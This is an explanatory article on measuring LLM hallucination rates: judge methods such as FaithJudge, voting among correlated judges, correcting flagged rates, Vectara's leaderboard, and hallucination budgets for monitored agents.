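A stronger judge can give more reliable verdicts, but it can also be too expensive to run. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) compared recent judges with human faithfulness labels. Claude Opus 5 matched these labels best, but the study used Kimi K3 because running Opus 5 on all the data would have cost too much.

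FaithJudge, the method of Tamber and colleagues, instead shows the judge human-labelled answers based on the same source. For each answer, the prompt includes the words the annotators marked, the part of the source they referred to, and their label.

The researchers' conference poster gives an example about an explosion at a chemical plant in China. In the source, a chemical is "reportedly carcinogenic" and the plant "was slated for" the city of Xiamen before protests. In Grok 3's summary, the chemical is carcinogenic and the plant moved from Xiamen. FaithJudge flagged both changes and rejected the summary.

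The table gives balanced accuracy on FaithBench in percent. The middle column takes the best of the three ordinary prompts for each judge.

| Judge | Without labelled answers | FaithJudge |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 68.8 | 84.0 |
| GPT-4o | 65.9 | 79.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.6 | 77.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 64.3 | 73.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 57.9 | 71.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.9 | 60.8 |

With more labelled answers in the prompt, five of the six judges improved by 9 to 15 points. o3-mini caught more unfaithful summaries and wrongly flagged faithful ones only slightly more often. The gain was smaller on RAGTruth, where o3-mini rose from 81.6% to 85.4% on answers to questions and from 80.3% to 84.9% on summaries. Judges that match the annotators more closely should usually match each other more closely too, though the experiment didn't measure agreement between judges.

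FaithJudge can't score an answer to a document that nobody has annotated. Suppose people have labelled nine descriptions of the Vantaa plant and accepted "about 250" in three of them. A judge given those labels can use them to assess the same phrase in a tenth description. But they contain nothing about the headcount of a plant in Turku, or the mistakes that models tend to make about it. Some of the annotators' general strictness may carry over, since worked examples from other documents also helped judges on ClearFacts, though only by a few points. The method therefore suits leaderboards, which test many models on the same documents. It could also suit a company whose customers keep asking about the same few policies.

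### Why a vote often adds little

Many teams try to settle disagreements by majority vote. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and make independent errors, all three are right 51.2% of the time (0.8³) and exactly two are right 38.4% of the time (3 × 0.8² × 0.2), so the majority is right 89.6% of the time. If the judges always make the same errors, the majority is right 80% of the time, and the two extra judges don't improve accuracy.

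Tamber and colleagues combined the verdicts of GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B by vote, using FaithJudge prompts for all three. The vote scored 80.7%, only 1.2 points above GPT-4o alone and below o3-mini's 84.0%. If the judges' errors had been independent, it would have scored about 86%, assuming that each judge was as good at recognising faithful summaries as unfaithful ones. Adding o3-mini to the group lowered the score to 80.2%, because the three weaker judges could outvote it.

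Voting did help a different group, made up of o3-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick, which beat its best member on three of four sets. On RAGTruth summaries, the group scored 88.0%, compared with 84.9% for o3-mini alone.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how independent judges are. Nine models from seven families did natural language inference, the task behind most trained classifiers, on 1,000 sentence pairs from MNLI, and Kohli compared their labels with the majority label of 100 people. The number of independent votes that a panel is worth depends on the correlation between its members' errors:

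> effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

Here k is the number of judges, and φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. φ was 0.391, so nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes. An unlimited number of judges with the same correlation would be equivalent to only 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

The panel was right on 72.0% of the pairs, compared with 71.8% for its best member and about 94% for a simulated panel with independent errors. On two other datasets, the best member beat the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 points. That comparison somewhat favors the single judge, because a company needs human labels to find out which judge is best. The sample also contained many ambiguous pairs, but even on the pairs where people mostly agreed, the panel was worth only 2.67 independent votes.

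Using judges from different companies reduces their correlation only slightly. The average correlation was 0.44 between two OpenAI models and 0.39 between models from different families. The highest, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On the Vantaa answer, judges that all rely on what they learned in training will unanimously accept "in Finland", however many vote.

Models can also take different roles instead of voting. *MAM-AI* (2026) used two models to measure hallucinations in a medical assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar. Lynx 70B checked the answers first and caught most errors, but only 36% to 57% of its flags were correct. GPT-5 then reread every flagged answer and sorted the problem into a category, such as contradiction, unsupported addition, omission or refusal. Only contradictions and unsupported additions counted as hallucinations. This second step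 removes many false alarms, but it can't catch errors that Lynx missed. *MAM-AI* argues that models from different families share no blind spots, but Kohli's correlations make this doubtful.

### Sending disputed answers to people

Disagreement between judges helps identify uncertain cases. Kohli's nine judges all agreed on 319 of the 1,000 pairs and were right on 90.9% of those. On the other 681, the majority was right only 63.1% of the time. Having people label all the disputed pairs would leave just 29 errors, but those people would have to read more than two thirds of the data.

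*Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash to judge two sets of labelled news summaries. The models disagreed with each other on 8.5% of the first set and 6% of the second. Two of the researchers then reviewed 41 cases from the first set and 100 from the second in which the models and the original label did not all match.

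| Who disagreed | First set: reviewers sided with the model or models | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini against Gemini and the label | 1 of 12 | 3 of 10 |
| Gemini against GPT-5 Mini and the label | 6 of 8 | 20 of 27 |
| Both models against the label | 15 of 21 | 55 of 63 |

When the two models disagreed, the reviewers usually sided with Gemini, which flagged more errors. A company that reviewed only disagreements would never look at the 84 cases in the last row, where the models agreed. The reviewers judged both models wrong in 14 of them.

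As with ClearFacts, the reviewers read the models' explanations before deciding, which may have swayed them. Hiding the explanations until a reviewer has reached a first verdict would reduce this risk. The two reviewers also initially disagreed with each other on 12% of the cases from the first set and 17% from the second.

Disputed cases can also reveal faults that a company can fix. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (November 2026) used GPT-5.5 as a judge of customer-support replies and reviewed all 291 cases in which the model disagreed with human labels. Of these, 177 came from flaws in the annotation data or from different criteria, and 103 were errors that the judge had missed. Reviewing disagreements during development had also exposed missing business rules, damaged currency symbols, and a judge that wrongly accepted earlier dialogue as evidence. Adding a second judge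 with the same incomplete rules and damaged text would not have fixed these faults.

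## What does a reported hallucination rate tell you?

A hallucination rate on a leaderboard or a company's dashboard is usually the share of answers that a detector flagged. That share includes false alarms and leaves out the errors the detector missed, so it can be far too high or too low. On RAGTruth's questions, 18% of the answers were unfaithful, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged about 32%. On the clear cases in FaithBench, 66% of the summaries were unfaithful, but HHEM-2.1-Open flagged about 6% when given whole summaries.

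### Correcting a flagged rate

If a detector's sensitivity and specificity are known, simple algebra gives the true rate. The flagged answers are the unfaithful ones it catches plus the faithful ones it wrongly flags:

> flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives:

> true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

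On RAGTruth's questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a sensitivity of 0.856 and, as worked out earlier, a specificity of 0.795, so it wrongly flagged 20.5% of the answers without hallucinations. Suppose a company uses the same judge, it is equally accurate on the company's answers, and the dashboard shows a hallucination rate of 25%. The true rate is then (0.25 − 0.205) / (0.856 − 0.205), or about 7%. Of the 250 answers flagged in every 1,000, about 59 would contain hallucinations and 191 would be false alarms.

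If the dashboard shows 20%, the formula gives −0.8%, which is impossible. A judge that wrongly flags 20.5% of faithful answers should flag about 20.5% even when every answer is faithful. With a few hundred answers, a shortfall of half a percentage point could be due to chance. But if the judge flagged only 10% of several thousand answers, its specificity on this company's data would have to be at least 0.90, well above the 0.795 measured on RAGTruth.

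A negative result at least shows that the borrowed error rates are wrong. A wrong specificity is more dangerous when it gives a believable result. All the true rates below come from the same flagged rate of 25% and sensitivity of 0.856.

| Specificity on the company's data | True rate |
|---|---|
| 0.76 | 1.6% |
| 0.795 | 6.9% |
| 0.85 | 14.2% |
| 0.90 | 19.8% |

Sensitivity matters much less here. With a specificity of 0.795, raising the sensitivity from 0.75 to 0.95 only lowers the estimated true rate from 8.3% to 6.0%, because most answers are faithful and most flags are false alarms.

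A detector's error rates change a lot between datasets. When Tamber and colleagues tested HHEM-2.1-Open on whole summaries, its balanced accuracy was 76.6% on news summaries by older models, 69.4% on summaries of meetings, 64.4% on RAGTruth's summaries and 52.6% on FaithBench.

A detector's error rates may also change with the model that writes the answers. Shen (2026), in *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, scored answers by how closely their sentences resembled the retrieved passages. On average, faithful answers from three Llama 2 models scored higher than unfaithful ones, as expected, but the reverse was true for GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B. One unfaithful GPT-4 answer, about cleaning under a laptop keyboard, got a perfect score because its wording closely followed the passages. The evidence is weak, since GPT-4's 146 test answers probably included only about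 six unfaithful ones, and the method did only slightly better than guessing overall. Still, a company that switches to another answering model should measure its detector's error rates again.

### Vectara's leaderboard

The best-known public hallucination rates come from Vectara, which has ranked models since 2023. Each model summarises a set of articles, and HHEM scores every summary. A model's hallucination rate is the share of its summaries that score below 0.5. No person or second detector checks the scores.

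Vectara launched the current version in late 2025, after the best models had bunched together at the top of the old one. It uses over 7,700 articles, up from 1,000, on subjects from sport to law and medicine. Some are as long as 32,000 tokens. About half of the articles are complex texts, such as a manual explaining how a chip's pins control its start-up. Vectara keeps the articles private so that developers can't tune their models to them, but this also prevents outsiders from checking the verdicts.

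At launch, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap Google model, had the lowest rate, at 3.3%. Google's much stronger Gemini 3 Pro was at 13.6%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, GPT-OSS-120B, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1, all of which can reason before answering, were above 10%. These are 2025 models, and Vectara has added others since. The project was last updated on May 11, 2026, according to *hallucination-leaderboard*, a description of it by the software agency DEV.co.

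Rates on the new leaderboard were much higher than on the old one, which Vectara attributes to longer and harder articles. The detector also changed. In August 2025, Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard* still used HHEM-2.1, while DEV.co lists HHEM-2.3 for the new one. Vectara changed the prompt too, so you can't tell from the two sets of rates how much any model has improved or declined.

The rate covers only the articles a model summarises. Suppose a model would fail on 6% of all articles, but refuses the hardest 5%, where it would have failed half the time. Its published rate would be 3.7%. Vectara therefore publishes the share of articles each model summarised, and its chart of the 25 best models at launch included only models that had summarised at least 95% of the articles.

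### Could HHEM explain the gap?

The difference between 3.3% and 13.6% is too large to be due to chance. With about 7,700 articles, the margins of error are roughly 0.4 and 0.8 percentage points. But a larger set of articles doesn't reduce errors that the detector makes consistently.

The correction formula shows which detector errors could produce the gap. HHEM can't have wrongly flagged more than 3.3% of Flash-Lite's faithful summaries, because its false alarms alone would then have exceeded the published rate. If its error rates were the same for both models, it also wrongly flagged at most 3.3% of Gemini 3 Pro's faithful summaries, and at least 10.7% of all that model's summaries were unfaithful. The table gives the true hallucination rates under four invented pairs of error rates.

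| Unfaithful summaries caught | Faithful summaries flagged | Flash-Lite's true rate | Gemini 3 Pro's true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0% | 3.7% | 15.1% |
| 90% | 3% | 0.3% | 12.2% |
| 56% | 0% | 5.9% | 24.3% |
| 56% | 3% | 0.6% | 20.0% |

Gemini 3 Pro's rate is more than ten points higher than Flash-Lite's in every row, though the ratio between them ranges from 4 to about 35. The gap could be much smaller only if HHEM's error rates differed between the two models' summaries. For example, HHEM might miss more of Flash-Lite's errors because they are subtler, or it might raise more false alarms on Gemini 3 Pro's summaries because of how they are written.

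Length is one possible cause. If each sentence has a 1% chance of containing an error, 4.9% of five-sentence summaries and 14.0% of fifteen-sentence summaries will contain at least one. The longer summaries really are unfaithful more often, even though the error rate per sentence is the same. HHEM's false alarms could also become more frequent as summaries get longer.

Vectara publishes each model's average summary length, which allows a rough check of whether length explains differences in hallucination rate. In November 2023, the *Hallucination Leaderboard* reported a rate of 3.0% for GPT-4, which averaged 81 words per summary, and 5.1% for Llama 2 70B, which averaged 85. Length can hardly explain that difference. The same check on the 2025 models would require comparing models that write summaries of similar length.

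Vectara also found that hallucination rates generally rose with article length. Models may make more errors on long texts, HHEM may raise more false alarms on them, or both. Errors by the models are the likelier explanation, because HHEM-2.3 was about equally accurate on short and long interviews in Vectara's earlier test. But the cutoff between short and long in that test was 4,608 characters, and the longest articles on the leaderboard are far longer than that.

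Inference is a harder problem. The leaderboard's prompt limits models to the passage and adds "Do not infer." A model that writes "vehicle batteries" when the passage says "batteries for buses" breaks that rule, even though the statement follows from the passage. Reasoning models may make more such inferences or add more background. If HHEM flags these additions, the published rate will count harmless ones together with serious errors.

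### What people found in DeepSeek's summaries

Vectara checked this for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 in early 2025. R1's rate on the old leaderboard was 14.3%, compared with 3.9% for DeepSeek-V3, the model DeepSeek built it from. In *Why does Deepseek-R1 hallucinate so much?*, Xu and Mendelevitch found that R1 tended to "overhelp" by adding true information that the source didn't contain, and concluded that reasoning was probably not the main cause. Mendelevitch, who worked at Vectara, said in Semafor's article *DeepSeek hallucinates more than other AI models* that DeepSeek had failed to preserve other abilities while training R1 to reason. Reasoning models from OpenAI and Google had the lowest rates on the leaderboard at that time.

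Vectara also compared four detection methods with human labels of the two models' summaries:

| Method | Agreement with people on R1 | Agreement on V3 |
|---|---|---|
| HHEM | 88% | 70% |
| Judge with a simple prompt | 14% | 63% |
| Judge told to reason step by step | 17% | 67% |
| Judge told to reason sentence by sentence | 78% | 62% |

Vectara probably chose mostly summaries that HHEM had already flagged. In a random sample of R1's summaries, most would be faithful, so even a judge that passed everything would agree with people most of the time. Agreement of 14% makes sense if people considered nearly all the summaries unfaithful and the judge passed nearly all of them.

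In that case, 88% and 70% are close to HHEM's precision on the two models, and about 12.6% of R1's summaries and 2.7% of V3's were both flagged and unfaithful. R1's higher rate would be real under a strict definition of faithfulness. The figures would not measure the errors HHEM missed, and a reader who doesn't mind true additions would still consider 14.3% an overestimate.

### Claude 3.5 Sonnet in fourth place, or seventh

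*FaithBench* shows how much the treatment of harmless additions can change a ranking. Its first version used human labels to rank ten 2024 models in three ways. The strictest count included benign statements, which are absent from the source but true or reasonable. The table shows five of the models, with their ranks in brackets.

| Model | Unwanted only | Plus questionable | Plus benign | Rank on Vectara's leaderboard |
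|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39% (1) | 52% (1) | 66% (2) | 1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44% (2) | 54% (2) | 62% (1) | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 49% (4) | 62% (5) | 84% (7) | 6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 52% (5) | 59% (4) | 66% (2) | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54% (6) | 70% (6) | 80% (6) | 5 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet came fourth when only unwanted hallucinations counted and seventh when benign ones counted too. In 21% of its summaries, the worst fault was a benign addition, compared with about 7% for Gemini 1.5 Flash. A company that wants background information in its summaries could reasonably prefer Claude, while one that forbids it should choose Gemini. *FaithBench* notes that Galileo, another company with a hallucination leaderboard, ranked Claude 3.5 Sonnet first among proprietary models.

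The ranking is less certain than it looks. Judging by the percentages, each model was scored on 61 summaries, so Claude, in fourth place, had one more unfaithful summary than the third-place model and two fewer than the fifth. The rates are high because *FaithBench* chose articles on which detectors disagreed, and it warns that its rankings may not hold for ordinary articles.

Vectara's leaderboard nevertheless ranks the ten models in much the same order as the human labels do. The rank correlation is 0.90 for unwanted hallucinations and 0.96 when questionable ones count as well (1 would mean identical rankings). HHEM-2.1-Open was barely better than guessing on individual summaries in this set, but a detector that misses most errors can still rank models correctly if it misses a similar share of each model's errors. The leaderboard also averages over many more articles than this set contains.

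Even if a leaderboard ranks models correctly, its hallucination rates may not hold in other settings. The next table compares the 2023 leaderboard with Shen's counts of RAGTruth's human labels for answers to questions.

| Model | Summaries flagged by HHEM | Answers unfaithful according to people |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 3.0% | 4.4% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3.5% | 8.1% |
| Llama 2 70B | 5.1% | 32.4% |
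| Llama 2 13B | 5.9% | 40.2% |
| Llama 2 7B | 5.6% | 51.2% |

The models rank in almost the same order, but Llama 2 7B's rate is nine times higher in the last column. Both figures could be right because the tasks differ. A company that read 5.6% as the chance of an error in its own question-answering system would have badly underestimated that chance.

Rankings can also differ when the tests measure different things. HKU Business School's *Beware AI's Tall Tales* tested 37 models in Chinese and placed two versions of GPT-5 first and second, while GPT-5 had a hallucination rate above 10% on Vectara's leaderboard. The Hong Kong test combined factual errors with unfaithful ones, and broad factual knowledge helps a model avoid factual errors.

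### When a dashboard's rate changes

A company that monitors one system often cares more about changes than about the exact rate. If the detector's sensitivity and specificity stay the same, a rise in the flagged rate means a larger rise in the true rate. Suppose the company checks 5,000 answers each week, and the flagged rate goes from 24% one week to 28% the next. Chance is very unlikely to explain that rise. If the detector had Claude 3.5 Sonnet's error rates from RAGTruth, the true rate would have more than doubled, from 5.4% to 11.5%.

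But a drop in specificity from 0.795 to about 0.753 would produce the same rise with no change in the answers. Such a drop could happen if the judge's provider updates the model. tianpan.co's *Agent SLOs Without Ground Truth* (2026), a software engineering article, warns that such updates can look like a change in quality. A different prompt, a new document format or a fault in the trace could have the same effect.

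The overall rate can also change because the mix of requests changes. Suppose the detector flags 15% of short answers and 40% of long summaries. If summaries grow from 20% to 40% of the traffic, the overall rate will rise from 20% to 25%, even though neither kind of answer has become less faithful. Reporting a separate rate for each kind would show this.

To test for a change in the judge, the company can keep several hundred old answers with their sources and run the current judge on them every week. If the judge flags more of these unchanged answers than before, the judge has changed. If its verdicts on them stay stable while the rate on new answers rises within each kind of request, the new answers have probably become worse. They may instead have changed in a way that makes the judge flag them wrongly, and only human labels can rule that out.

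### Estimating the rate from human labels

The most direct way to estimate a true rate is to have people label a random sample of all answers, including those the detector passed. Suppose they find that 24 of 400 answers are unfaithful, or 6%. The 95% confidence interval, calculated with Wilson's method, runs from 4.1% to 8.8%. Quadrupling the sample halves the width of the interval:

| Answers labelled | Unfaithful | 95% interval |
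|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 2.8% to 12.5% |
| 400 | 24 | 4.1% to 8.8% |
| 1,600 | 96 | 4.9% to 7.3% |

If people find no unfaithful answers in a sample of 300, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%.

A detector can make the same amount of human work go further. Suppose it flags 25% of a month's answers. People label 200 random flagged answers and find 46 unfaithful (23%), then label 200 random unflagged ones and find 3 (1.5%). Weighting each result by its share of the traffic gives the overall rate:

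> 0.25 × 23% + 0.75 × 1.5% = 6.9%

The margin of error is about 1.9 points, compared with 2.5 for a simple random sample of 400. A simple random sample would need about 660 answers to match it. This method doesn't use a sensitivity or specificity from another dataset. It also works with a poor detector, though it then improves precision less.

The interval accounts for random sampling error but not for labeling mistakes. If annotators mistakenly mark 3% of faithful answers as unfaithful, the estimate will be almost three points too high, however many answers they label. Even trained annotators make many mistakes when working alone, so at least two people should label each answer independently, using a written rule for cases such as "in Finland".

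### Service targets for faithfulness

In September 2026, *What if your agent's hallucinations had a budget?*, from the monitoring software company Grafana Labs, proposed managing AI agents' behaviour with service level objectives, which engineers already use for websites. An example is a target that 99% of requests get a response within two seconds over 28 days. The remaining 1% is the error budget, the amount of failure a company accepts. Grafana advises against a 100% target because the last improvements cost the most.

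For an agent, a judge scores conversations and the company sets a target for the share that pass. If the judge rates groundedness from one to five, a score of four or more could count as a pass. Grafana recommends a separate target for each behaviour, such as groundedness, harmful language and cost, because an average could hide a failure in one of them.

This gives a team a clear reason to stop and investigate, but the failures counted against the budget are the judge's verdicts, which can be wrong. Suppose an agent gives 10,000 answers in 28 days and the target is 95%, which allows 500 failures. A judge with Claude 3.5 Sonnet's error rates on RAGTruth would fail about 2,050 answers even if all of them were faithful. If 5% were unfaithful, it would fail about 2,380, and the budget would run out on the sixth day.

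A lenient judge has the opposite effect. In AIMultiple's test, Opik missed 56% of fabricated answers and raised no false alarms. At those error rates, an agent with 10% unfaithful answers would have a reported failure rate of 4.4% and meet the 95% target. A team could also meet a target by lowering the pass mark from four to three.

A company should therefore measure its judge against human labels before it chooses a target. If the judge had Claude 3.5 Sonnet's error rates, a 75% pass rate would mean that about 7% of answers were unfaithful, so a target that looks lax could be quite strict. The company needs to recalculate the target whenever the judge, its prompt or the pass mark changes.

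tianpan.co suggests two budgets. A fast one uses automatic signals and sends alerts immediately. A slower one uses a sample graded against a trusted standard, comes with a confidence interval, and is the number that managers review each week. If a judge does the grading and agrees with people only 70% of the time, the slower number is an approximation too, and the article recommends recalibrating it every quarter. With 400 human labels a week, a company would probably notice a rise in the true rate from 6% to 12% within a week. It would usually need several weeks of labels to distinguish a rise from 6% to 8% from chance.
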